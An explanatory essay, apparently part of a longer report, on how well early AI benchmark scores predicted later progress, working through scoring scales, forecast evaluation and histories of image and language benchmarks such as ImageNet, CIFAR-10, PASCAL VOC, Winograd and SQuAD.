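# How Well Early AI Benchmark Scores Predicted Later Progress

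## What does a benchmark score measure, and what could it predict?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems over time. The tasks might be thousands of photographs to label, a few hundred exam questions to answer, or a few hundred software bugs to fix. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces the practice to the 1960s, when buyers ran standard programs on rival computers to decide which to buy. In the 1980s, IBM and the American defence research agency DARPA applied the idea to speech recognition and machine translation. Competitors worked from the same public data, and a referee scored their entries.

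A benchmark's tasks stay the same while AI systems change, so its scores over time form a record of progress. Forecasters, companies and governments look to that record for hints about what AI will do next. The record is hardest to interpret at the beginning, when a new benchmark has only one or two low scores. A low early score might mean that the skill is decades away, or only that nobody has tried very hard yet. We can now check such interpretations against more than ten years of scores and forecasts.

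### From answers to a score

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of tasks that a system gets right. The error rate is the share it gets wrong, so a system with 80% accuracy has an error rate of 20%. The state of the art is the best score reported for any system up to a given date. The launch score is the state of the art when the benchmark came out.

A launch score of 5% reflects the designers' choice of questions as well as the state of AI. A benchmark on which every current system scores 95% doesn't distinguish between those systems, so designers look for tasks that current systems mostly fail. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark makers generally set the difficulty to separate current and near-future systems.

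The lowest meaningful score on a benchmark is often above zero. On a test with four options per question, random guessing scores about 25%, which is called the chance level. A common correction subtracts the chance level c from the raw score s and rescales the result so that chance becomes 0% and a perfect score stays 100%. The formula is (s − c)/(1 − c), which turns a raw 28% on a four-option test into 4%.

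A system that answers every question correctly can still score below 100%, because answer keys contain mistakes. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions from many academic fields, in *HLE-Verified*. They found 668 questions valid as released, repaired 1,143, and set aside 689 whose validity they could not determine. Eight leading language models scored on average 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised version, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. Mistakes in a benchmark can therefore hold down later scores, and correcting them partway through its use can raise scores even if the systems have not improved.

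A human baseline is the score that people get on the same tasks, and it depends heavily on which people are tested. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who would get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI. Many baselines don't meet this standard; *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) lists small convenience samples and mismatched test sets among the usual faults. People also disagree with answer keys. Across the nine benchmarks in *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025), participants gave the official answer only 69.7% of the time on average. A system can therefore pass "human level" while still scoring well below the maximum.

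A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates systems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation with the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the gap's standard error (the typical random error from using a finite number of questions). The index approaches 1 as the top scores get closer together, and it was 0.7 or higher for 29 of 60 language benchmarks.

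That count depends heavily on how the index treats test size. To keep very large tests from dominating the results, the team treats a test of n questions as if it had only √n. A benchmark with 10,000 questions and leaders at 90% and 88% then gets an index of about 0.82, although a two-point gap on 10,000 questions would ordinarily be statistically significant. When the team used n instead, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands, though their ranking changed little. The index also rises when the leaders cluster at a low score, far from any ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and note that a new kind of system can end it. Stagnation is more likely to mislead readers of early scores than clustering near the ceiling is, because flat, low scores look like a lasting limit.

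### Why percentage points mislead

A system that goes from 2% to 4% on a benchmark has doubled the number of tasks it can do. One that goes from 50% to 52% has also gained two percentage points, but it has added only one task for every 25 it could already do. Near the top of the scale, the same gain has a large effect on errors, since going from 96% to 98% halves the error rate.

Converting scores to log-odds stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The odds of a score p are p/(1 − p), the number of right answers per wrong answer, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm, ln(p/(1 − p)). A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 10% has −2.20, and 90% has +2.20.

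| Rise in score | Percentage points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 0.20 |
| 50% to 52% | 2 | 0.08 |
| 96% to 98% | 2 | 0.71 |

Log-odds have another advantage for forecasting. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) models a system's score as an S-shaped function of the difference between the system's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D. The log-odds of the score are then a straight line, α(C − D), where the slope α depends on how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If capability grows by the same amount each year, so do the log-odds, while the percentage rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. A benchmark score that starts at 2% and gains 0.8 in log-odds every year will be about 4%, 9%, 18%, 33% and 53% over the next five years. On a chart of percentages,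 the last two years look like a breakthrough, even though capability grew at the same pace throughout.

Converting scores to log-odds causes problems, mostly for low scores. Log-odds are undefined at exactly 0% and 100%, so analysts clip the data. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) clips at 0.5% and 99.5%, which makes scores of 0% and 0.4% identical. The conversion also magnifies noise in low scores. Six right answers out of 300 make 2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.7% to 4.3%. That interval spans nearly two units of log-odds, more than the gains from 2% to 4% and from 10% to 20% combined. On multiple-choice tests, correcting for guessing can greatly change the measured gain. A rise from 26.5% to 28% on a four-option test is worth 0.08 in raw log-odds and 0.71 after the correction.

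Measurement theorists also disagree about whether the units mean anything. According to *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), some treat a comparison of log-odds as meaningful in itself, while others object that any order-preserving transformation of the underlying ability scale would fit the data equally well. On the objectors' view, equal steps in log-odds are equal only by convention, so a chart of them cannot show whether AI is "really" speeding up. The objection seems right, but it matters less for forecasting than for claims about true capability. Forecasters need a scale on which past movement helps predict future movement, and they can use old data to test whether log-odds provide one.

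### Same test, new test, real work

An early score might predict later scores on the same test, scores on new tests of the same skill, or what systems can do outside tests. A score that predicts one of these well may not predict the others.

Later scores on the same test are the easiest to predict, because the tasks and the scoring rule don't change. They are also the easiest to inflate, because test questions can leak into training data, and a system that has memorised the answers will score above its ability. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this problem as a growing concern.

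The cleanest experiment on whether benchmark scores predict results on new tests of the same skill comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test sets for two collections of labelled photographs, ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10, by repeating the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet test and by 3 to 15 on the new CIFAR-10 test, which the team attributes to slightly harder photographs. The systems' ranking hardly changed, and each point gained on the corresponding old test went with a gain of 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. The newest systems lost the least, whereas they should have lost the most if researchers had merely tuned them to the old photographs. A forecaster could have relied on the old ranking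 but would have overestimated accuracy on the new tests.

Scores on quite different tests are also correlated. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) compared 96 model configurations (a configuration is one model at one effort setting) on twelve benchmarks, ranging from academic knowledge to paid professional work. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, and the average rank correlation was 0.79. This is partly because newer systems do better at nearly everything, and release date alone accounts for half the variance in the main common factor. But most of the overlap remained when Zhu removed the effect of release date, with that factor's share of the common variance falling from 74.5% to 59.6%.

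Two benchmarks with the same word in their titles may not test the same skill, so a benchmark's correlations with other benchmarks are a better guide to what it measures than its label. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) finds that model rankings on the accuracy score of BBQ, a test of social bias, agree better with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) finds that commonsense tests are uneven predictors of later language tasks after controlling for a model's size and general ability.

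People usually want a benchmark score to predict what a system can do outside tests, but this is the kind of prediction with the weakest evidence. The problem is one of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability that people claim it measures. Raji and colleagues argue that no finite dataset can represent something as broad as "visual understanding" or "language understanding". According to Zhu, the review *Measuring what Matters* (2025) covered 445 benchmarks, and only 53.4% of them offered any evidence of construct validity.

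*RealSWE* (2026) is a small test of how much this matters in software. It reworded a coding benchmark's requests to resemble those of real users, which are shorter and leave more out. All seven models then solved fewer tasks, and one climbed from fourth place to second, so the ranking was less stable than in the photograph experiment. The reworded benchmark was still a test, with fixed tasks and automatic scoring. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that any task precise enough to benchmark is precise enough for developers to optimise for, which leaves the messier parts of real work unmeasured.

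### What counts as a jump

A jump is a score far above what the earlier trend or earlier forecasts implied. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, written for a study of technologies from ships to explosives, gives the most explicit method for measuring a jump's size. It converts the gain from a new record into years of progress at the previous rate, then subtracts the years that actually passed. If a measure stood at 600 units five years ago, had been growing by 2 units a year and now stands at 800, the 200 new units represent 100 years of progress in 5, a discontinuity of 95 years. A discontinuity of ten years counts as substantial and one of a hundred as large.

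The size of a discontinuity in benchmark scores depends on the scale. Suppose the state of the art is 5%, 7% and 9% in three successive years and then 45% in the fourth. In percentage points, the old rate was 2 a year, so the 36-point gain is 18 years of progress in one, a discontinuity of 17 years. In log-odds, the old rate was about 0.32 a year and the new gain is 2.11, so the discontinuity is only 5.7 years. Scores jump on both scales, but the discontinuity passes the ten-year threshold only in percentage points. Few benchmarks last ten years, so smaller discontinuities also deserve attention. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* treats a 2007 jump in computer chess, equal to slightly more than five years of progress, as a discontinuity.

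AI Impacts also excludes any data point with fewer than two earlier ones, the minimum for a trend, and reserves the word "robust" for clear breaks from a well-established trend. New benchmarks often meet neither condition. For them, forecasts written beforehand are a better standard, if they were specific enough to be proved wrong.

### How to judge a forecast

A usable forecast specifies its exact target, such as the state of the art on a given benchmark under given rules, and its horizon, the time between the forecast and the date it concerns. It also includes a measure of uncertainty, which is usually a probability interval for a quantity, such as "80% likely to fall between 15% and 40%", and is a single probability for a yes-or-no question.

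Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen, and about 80% of the forecaster's 80% intervals contain the true value. A forecaster can be calibrated without being useful, for example by giving every question the long-run average frequency. The Brier score therefore also depends on sharpness, meaning how close the stated probabilities are to 0 or 1. It is the average of (x − y)², where x is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 10% scores 0.81 on that question and one who gave it 60% scores 0.16. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

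The score also encourages forecasters to report what they believe, a property that *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls being proper. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 30% chance. By that belief, saying 30% has an expected score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.30 for saying 0%, and lower scores are better.

These tools work less well on AI questions because benchmark scores tend to rise together, as Zhu's correlations show. One strong new model can settle twenty questions at once in the same direction. Twenty misses of that kind are much weaker evidence of bad judgement than twenty misses on unrelated questions, and twenty such hits are similarly weak evidence of good judgement.

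A backtest hides later data from a forecasting method and scores the method's predictions against them. It gives forecasters some of the information they would get by waiting for new results, but sooner. The test is less reliable if the researcher chooses which curve to fit after seeing the later data, because that choice lets those data influence the predictions even if the curve is fitted only to earlier data.

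*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) divides forecasting into statistical and judgmental techniques. Statistical techniques relate performance to either time or an input. Trend extrapolation fits a curve to past scores over time and extends it. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig extended thirty years of computer chess ratings and correctly predicted that a machine would overtake the world's best player in 1997. Experience curves and scaling laws use an input instead of time. Under an experience curve, cost or error falls by a fixed fraction with each doubling of cumulative effort. Under a scaling law, a model's prediction error follows a power law in its size, its data and its training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Judgmental techniques ask people for forecasts, either through surveys of AI researchers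 or through tournaments in which organisers score entrants' probabilities once the outcomes are known.

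## What did scores on the early image benchmarks foretell?

Image recognition has one of the longest benchmark records in AI, and some researchers recorded their predictions before the results came in. Four benchmarks make up most of that record. MNIST has small scanned images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 tiny photographs in ten categories, such as birds, cats and dogs. In PASCAL VOC, a yearly competition that ended in 2012, systems had to recognise and locate 20 kinds of object in ordinary photographs. ImageNet's yearly competition ran from 2010 to 2017, with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million labelled training photographs.

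Early success at reading digits was a poor guide to how neural networks would do on harder images. In the late 1980s and 1990s the computer scientist Yann LeCun trained neural networks to read handwriting. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training changes gradually until the outputs match labelled examples. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, banks were using LeCun's technology on cheques by the mid-1990s, and at one point it read more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the United States. But when LeCun and others tried neural networks on larger and more complex images, the results were poor, and many researchers moved on to other methods.

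Results on photographs were similarly mixed. Parikh and Zitnick (2010) compared people with machines on several image collections. The machines came close to human accuracy on contrived collections and outdoor scenes, but people were far ahead on indoor scenes and PASCAL VOC. A forecaster in 2010 could therefore have reached very different conclusions about machine vision depending on the benchmark.

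### Forecasting ImageNet from two results

ImageNet's organisers counted an answer as right if the correct category was among a system's five guesses. Under this rule, random guessing has an error rate of 99.5%, and one 2014 entry had the same error rate. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) lists the winning error rates up to 2014. He, Zhang and colleagues report their own winning result for 2015 in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the figure for 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification contest.

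A forecaster at the end of 2011 would have had only the first two results. The winning error rate had fallen from 28.2% to 25.8%, a drop of 2.4 percentage points, or 8.5%. The forecaster could have assumed that it would keep falling by 2.4 points each year, or by 8.5% of the previous year's error.

| Year | Winning error (%) | Straight-line forecast (%) | Constant-proportion forecast (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
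| 2010 | 28.2 | | |
| 2011 | 25.8 | | |
| 2012 | 16.4 | 23.4 | 23.6 |
| 2013 | 11.7 | 21.0 | 21.6 |
| 2014 | 6.7 | 18.6 | 19.8 |
| 2015 | 3.57 | 16.2 | 18.1 |
| 2016 | – | 13.8 | 16.5 |
| 2017 | 2.25 | 11.4 | 15.1 |

Extending the trend in log-odds gives 23.5% for 2012 and 17.6% for 2015, so the choice of scale hardly matters. All three forecasts for 2012 were about seven points too high, and those for 2015 were between four and a half and five times the actual error rate. If the winning error had kept falling by the same proportion each year, it would not have reached 3.57% until 2033.

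The 2012 winner was AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto. Its error rate was 9.4 points lower than the previous winner's, a gain in one year equal to 3.9 years of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the jump at three years of progress using the raw error rate, four using its logarithm and six using its reciprocal, all below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a substantial discontinuity. AI Impacts also calls the shape of the trend "entirely ambiguous", since there were only two earlier results.

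Two results were weak evidence even about the methods that produced them. The Xerox team won in 2011 with an error rate of 25.8%, but got 27.1% in 2012. The best 2012 entry apart from AlexNet got 26.2%, also slightly worse than the 2011 winner. The forecasts of about 23.5% were therefore too optimistic about the old methods, though far too pessimistic about the contest as a whole. The old methods may have stalled partly because the test changed: the organisers changed 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and another 90 in 2012.

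The forecast also depended heavily on which two results it used. The Xerox team had cut its error from 33.6% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011. A forecaster who extended that team's trend and ignored the 2010 winner would have predicted 18.0% for 2012. That is close to the actual result, but the Xerox team's next entry had a higher error than its 2011 entry.

The same arithmetic works much better if it starts after the change of method. The winning error fell by 28.7% between 2012 and 2013. Assuming the same proportional fall every year gives 8.3% for 2014, 6.0% for 2015 and 3.0% for 2017, compared with actual values of 6.7%, 3.57% and 2.25%. These forecasts are still too high, but by a factor of 1.7 at most. A straight line through the 2012 and 2013 results is closer for 2014, at 7.0%, but falls below zero in 2016.

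### What changed in 2012

The winning systems of 2010 and 2011 first described each photograph with features that people had designed, such as the directions of edges in each small patch, then used a fairly simple classifier to learn which features went with which category. AlexNet learned its features directly from the pixels. It was a deep convolutional network, which passes an image through several layers, many of which slide small learned filters across the whole picture.

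LeCun had built convolutional networks two decades before AlexNet, and Understanding AI finds few differences between his designs and AlexNet's. AlexNet was much larger, with eight layers and 60 million parameters, compared with seven layers and 60,000 parameters in a network LeCun described in 1998.

A network that large needed far more computing power and labelled examples than researchers had in the 1990s. The Toronto team trained it on two graphics processing units (GPUs), chips made for video games, hundreds of times faster than they could have on an ordinary processor. The examples came from ImageNet, whose creators had paid online workers to label them.

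According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), the ImageNet contests of 2010 and 2011 had no deep learning entries, and the 2012 contest had one. Because a record score reflects only the methods that people have tried, the early ImageNet scores were good evidence of how far hand-designed features could go with a million photographs, but little evidence of what a large network could learn from the same photographs.

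At the time, the low scores seemed to show that the benchmark was too hard. Eleven teams took part in 2010 and only four in 2011. Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, later wrote that she had begun to wonder whether it "was too much for most algorithms to handle". More useful evidence came from outside the contest. In 2009, Geoffrey Hinton's group at Toronto had used GPUs to train a neural network to recognise speech, and the quality of the results surprised him. A forecaster would have learned more by asking which promising methods were still missing from ImageNet than by looking at the winning scores. But neural networks had done so badly on large images before that betting on them would have taken some nerve.

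Researchers quickly took up convolutional networks after AlexNet won. Russakovsky and colleagues count 24 teams in 2013, more than in the previous three years combined, and 36 in 2014, and most of them used these networks. Some of the fast progress after 2012 was therefore due to much more effort, rather than to the method alone.

The same problem appeared on a smaller scale within deep learning. Adding layers had improved networks for several years, but He and colleagues found that it could also make them worse. Counting only the first guess, their ordinary 34-layer network had an error rate of 28.5%, against 27.9% for the 18-layer one. The deeper network also did worse on its training photographs, so it was failing to learn them rather than memorising them. The team then added shortcuts that let each block of layers pass its input straight through and learn only a correction. With shortcuts,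 the 34-layer network had an error rate of 25.0%, while the 18-layer network stayed at 27.9%. The 2015 winner combined several such networks of up to 152 layers. A forecast that treated the results for ordinary deep networks as a limit on depth would have been wrong within months.

### Karpathy's guess about CIFAR-10

The clearest written forecast from this period is in a blog post by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* (2011). The best system at the time was about 80% accurate. It reduced small patches of the training photographs to 4,000 typical ones and described each new photograph by its resemblance to them.

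Karpathy tested how well a person would do by classifying 400 photographs himself, using a program that showed them one at a time. He got about 94% right, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 91% to 96%. He attributed most of his errors to photographs that were "really unfair", such as animals with only part of the body in view.

He then guessed that machines would find it hard to go above 80%, though improvements might be possible up to about 85–90%. His main reason was that the 50,000 training photographs seemed too few to contain examples of everything in the test. He concluded this after looking up the training photographs that most resembled each test photograph.

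In 2015 Karpathy added a note calling his prediction "way off", because the state of the art had reached 95%. The top of his range would have halved the 2011 error rate, from 20% to 10%. The actual error rate fell to 5% within four years, and to 1.6% for the best of the systems that Recht and colleagues later collected. In log-odds, the gain by 2015 was almost twice the largest he had thought likely.

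Karpathy's guess was a much better forecast for the kind of method he was looking at. Recht and colleagues built their own version of the best approach to CIFAR-10 before convolutional networks, and it reached 85.6% accuracy, just inside Karpathy's range. He had worked out roughly how the system of the time operated, but he mistakenly treated its limits as limits on machines in general. The supposed shortage of data was also a limit of the method, because convolutional networks passed 95% with the same 50,000 photographs.

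Karpathy already had a better guide in his own score of 94%, which showed that the photographs contain enough information for at least that accuracy. This was a strong reason not to put the ceiling at 85% or 90%, though it didn't indicate when machines would reach 94%. The post gave no date or probabilities, so it is hard to score as a forecast, but it was specific enough for Karpathy to see that he was wrong.

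### The plateau on PASCAL VOC

PASCAL VOC's detection contest was harder than labelling a photograph because a system had to draw a box around each object as well as name it. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the area the two boxes covered together. The score, mean average precision, was averaged over the 20 kinds of object and ran from 0% to 100%. It rose when a system found more of the objects and ranked correct boxes above false alarms.

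Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, wrote that detection scores had "plateaued" from 2010 to 2012, with teams making small gains by combining existing systems. The contest's organisers, Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, gave a slightly more favourable account in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*. They scored all the entries from 2009 to 2012 on the same test photographs, so changes in the test could not affect the comparison. The best detection scores had risen gradually for most kinds of object, though less than scores for naming what was in a photograph. On either account, the trend through those years would have predicted continued slow progress.

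Girshick and colleagues then introduced R-CNN, which proposed about 2,000 regions of a photograph that might contain an object, ran a convolutional network like AlexNet on each one, and classified the results. It scored 53.7% on the 2010 version of the test, while the four earlier systems in their comparison scored between 33.4% and 40.4%. The one that scored 35.1% used the same method of proposing regions, so R-CNN's 18.6-point lead over it comes from what each system did with the regions afterwards.

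No one could have predicted this from PASCAL VOC's history alone, because it depended on data from another benchmark. In 2012, PASCAL VOC had 11,540 photographs for training and validation, too few to train a large network from scratch. Girshick and colleagues first trained theirs on ImageNet, which had about a hundred times as many, and then adjusted it on PASCAL VOC photographs. The adjustment alone raised its score by eight points.

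The 2012 ImageNet result was a better clue to the next PASCAL VOC score than three years of PASCAL VOC scores were, but it was not a clear one. Researchers at the 2012 ImageNet workshop argued about whether AlexNet's success at naming objects would carry over to detecting them. Another team trained a network to predict the boxes directly and scored only 30.5% on the 2007 version of PASCAL VOC, compared with 58.5% for R-CNN. Most entries in ImageNet's 2013 detection contest also used convolutional networks, and their results varied widely. In early 2013 a forecaster had good reason to expect that somebody would break the plateau, but little basis for saying by how much.

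### New photographs, same ranking

These histories all depend on test photographs that researchers used repeatedly, so some of the recorded progress might have been progress only on those particular tests. Recht and colleagues found lower accuracy but almost the same ranking of models on newly collected photographs, and their results allow a check on the largest jump in the record, AlexNet's. Counting only the first guess, AlexNet's accuracy fell from 56.5% on the old ImageNet test to 44.0% on the new one, while the team's version of the best earlier method fell from 35.1% to 24.1%. AlexNet's lead therefore shrank only slightly, from 21.4 points to 19.9. Both figures exaggerate the lead, because the team's version of the earlier method was weaker than the original had been in 2012.

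The best model in the collection fell from 82.9% to 72.2% on the new test, where it ranked third. When allowed five guesses per image, the best models of 2018 lost 6 points of accuracy, which Recht and colleagues equate to about five years of progress.

The drop depended heavily on which photographs the team chose. The team built three test sets based on online workers' judgments of whether each candidate photograph showed the object in question. On the set whose photographs had the most agreement among workers, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test. On the set that best matched the original photographs' level of agreement, it was 11.8 points lower. That difference of about 14 points is as large as the gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks after AlexNet.

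Test design also affects claims about when machines passed people. *Deep Image* (2015) cites a human error rate of 5.1% on ImageNet, and the 2015 winner's rate was 3.57%. Korzekwa's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* accordingly dates superhuman performance to 2015, three years after machines reached beginner level, and estimates that reaching beginner level had taken more than 14 years. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues had five trained people label photographs and allowed more than one correct answer per photograph. They found that only models from 2020 matched the best of the five. On the 590 categories that are objects, people were still ahead, by 4% on the original test and 11% on the new one. If 2020 is the right date, machines took about eight years to cross the human range instead of three, which is still much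 less time than they had needed to reach it.

### Abilities missing from the 2016 table

By 2016, convolutional networks had spread well beyond the ImageNet contest. Networks built by Kaiming He and colleagues had won the 2015 object-detection contests on ImageNet and on COCO, a newer image collection. Within vision, a high ImageNet score was a good sign that a network would do well on other tasks. It is less clear what a forecaster in 2016 could have learned from such scores about the rest of AI.

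In November 2016, Andrew Ng, who had been the founding lead of Google's Brain team and then ran AI at the Chinese company Baidu, described the state of the field to business readers in *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now* (Ng, 2016). He wrote that almost all recent progress came from one type of system, which takes some input and quickly produces a simple response. Such a system learns from many labelled examples, and a photo tagger, for instance, needs tens to hundreds of thousands of pictures. His rule of thumb was that AI could probably automate, immediately or soon, any mental task that takes an ordinary person less than a second.

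The article included a table of inputs and responses. Ng's course slides, *Introduction to Deep Learning*, have a similar table that pairs images with object labels, audio with transcripts, English with Chinese, and camera and radar data with the positions of other cars. Erdil (2025) observes in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that the 2016 table omitted question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, the abilities people cared about most by 2025.

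It would be unfair to call the table a failed forecast, because its title limited it to "right now" and Ng allowed that a breakthrough towards higher levels of intelligence might come, though he saw no clear path to one. His one-second rule also doesn't imply that AI would be unable to do slower tasks. But the rule is a natural lesson to draw from ImageNet, where people recognise most objects at a glance, and a reader who planned around it would have prepared for better photo taggers and been surprised by programs that write software. Erdil finds the same habit among economists, who came to describe AI in general as a technology for making predictions while systems of Ng's type were dominant.

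Erdil argues that extending past trends is often the more reliable way to predict the rate of progress on tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. For tasks that AI cannot do, he would start from how hard the task is, using evidence such as the amount of computing in the human brain. The image benchmarks support only part of this. In 2011, machines could already do ImageNet tolerably well, with the right answer among five guesses 74% of the time, yet the trend gave a 2015 error rate at least four times too high. Trends worked tolerably on ImageNet once the dominant method had settled, which is a narrower condition than minimal competence. Erdil doesn't test his alternative on the image benchmarks, so they provide no evidence that estimates based on the brain would have done better.

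## What did scores on the early language benchmarks foretell?

In image recognition, extending the trend in scores predicted later scores tolerably well once researchers had settled on a method. Researchers in language processing changed methods several times between 2012 and 2024, and they replaced their benchmarks almost as often. Systems passed the human baseline on most of these benchmarks within four years, although most had started with a low score and a warning from their makers that progress would be hard.

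### Predicting the next word

The measure with the longest record is how well a program predicts the next word of a text. For many years researchers tested this on the Penn Treebank, a collection that includes about a million words from the Wall Street Journal. Their score, perplexity, is the exponential of the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the program gave to each word that actually came next. A program with a perplexity of 100 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 100 equally likely words, so a lower score is better.

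In 2012 a recurrent neural network, which processes a text one word at a time, had a perplexity (lower is better) of about 125 on the Penn Treebank. A larger network reached 78 in 2014, and a carefully tuned one reached 57 in 2017. OpenAI's GPT-2 scored 36 in February 2019, and its successor GPT-3 scored 20.5 in May 2020. These two language models learned by predicting the next word in huge amounts of internet text, and OpenAI tested them on the Treebank without further training on it.

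Between 2012 and 2017, perplexity fell by about 14% a year. Extending that trend gives 42 for 2019 and 36 for 2020, which are 1.2 and 1.75 times the actual scores. The ImageNet trend was wrong by a factor of more than four over the same number of years. The comparison is rough because perplexity is not an error rate, but word prediction clearly improved more steadily than image recognition. Perplexity fell faster when OpenAI moved to much larger networks and more text.

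It is hard to predict from a fall in perplexity which tasks a program will be able to do next, because scores on those tasks moved much less evenly than perplexity did.

### Two tests that began near chance

*The LAMBADA dataset* (Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2016) introduced a word-prediction test that the language models of the time could not do. Each item is a passage from a novel with the last word missing. The team discarded any passage whose last word got a probability of 0.00175 or more from any of four simple language models. They kept a remaining passage only if two people in a row guessed the word from the whole passage and ten others failed to guess it from the last sentence alone. About one in 25 of the passages shown to people met both conditions.

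The five language models that the team tested got 0% or 0.1% of the answers right. Choosing a random capitalised word from the passage scored 7.3%, the highest score at launch. The models' near-zero results were largely due to the filter. They got between 8.5% and 21.9% on unfiltered passages from the same novels, and Paperno and colleagues acknowledged that standard models were "bound to fail on it by design".

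Models with about the same accuracy could also differ greatly in how highly they ranked the right word. Two models had accuracy of about zero. One, a simple model that counted short word sequences and gave extra weight to recent words, typically ranked the right word 87th out of 60,000. The other, a basic recurrent network, typically ranked it 7,831st.

By October 2016 Zewei Chu and colleagues had raised the LAMBADA score to 49% by having a network choose its answer from the words in the passage. This made the task far easier, because the missing word appears earlier in more than 80% of the passages. GPT-2 reached 63% in 2019, and GPT-3 reached 76% in 2020. GPT-3's score rose to 86% when OpenAI used few-shot prompting, which means putting a few solved examples in the model's input without changing its parameters. The examples showed that the answer had to be a single word that ended the passage.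 The score was still below human accuracy, which OpenAI put at over 95%.

Scores on the Winograd Schema Challenge stayed near chance for much longer. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist, proposed it in 2010 as a replacement for the Turing test. A typical item is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", and the program has to decide whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer, so surface cues that work for one version fail for the other. Random guessing scores 50% and people score about 95%.

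*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best of six systems at the only contest, in 2016, scored 58% on 60 preliminary problems, too few to distinguish that score from chance. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to beat chance on the original sentences scored 57.1%, in 2018. The best score then rose to 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% in November 2019. A trend fitted before 2018 would have been flat.

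The change came from pretraining. Researchers trained a large network to predict words in general text, then adjusted it on a smaller set of examples of the target task, a step called fine-tuning. Earlier systems had relied on hand-written rules, web searches or networks trained on much less text. Pretraining was a general method, so no one could have foreseen it from the Winograd scores alone.

Some researchers did predict that the test would be solved. In 2011 the computer scientist Ed Hovy said that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the system that scored 72.5%. Also in 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence without making machines understand language.

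Hofstadter was only half right, because although a general method accounted for most of the progress, the best systems also trained on Winograd-style problems. Simple word associations were also enough to answer 13.6% of the sentences in one standard version of the test. Kocijan and colleagues, who include some of the test's creators, concluded that solving it does not show common sense. They also cite experiments in which scores dropped significantly after researchers corrected for lax scoring and other flaws. Hovy and Hofstadter predicted what happened better than the scores did, though neither man gave a date.

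### Reading comprehension and GLUE

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) contains more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages. Each answer is a stretch of text from the passage. The main score, F1, measures the word overlap between the system's answer and the correct one, so a partly correct answer earns partial credit. The score at launch was 51.0%, and the human baseline was 86.8%.

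That launch score came from a fairly simple statistical model that the team had built. To limit the number of candidate answers, the model considered only phrases that a grammar program had marked as units. Only 77.3% of the correct answers were such phrases, so the model could not have got much more than that exactly right. This limit came from the method, as it did with Karpathy's guess about CIFAR-10.

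Within four months of SQuAD's release, a neural network scored 70.3%. *NewsQA* (2016) reports that the best published result had reached 77.8% by November 2016. Rajpurkar and colleagues expected the remaining gap to human performance to be harder to close, and progress did slow. Systems from Alibaba and Microsoft passed the human baseline for exactly matching answers in January 2018. On F1, a Microsoft system reached 91.7% in September 2018, and BERT, a pretrained network from Google, scored 93.2% a month later.

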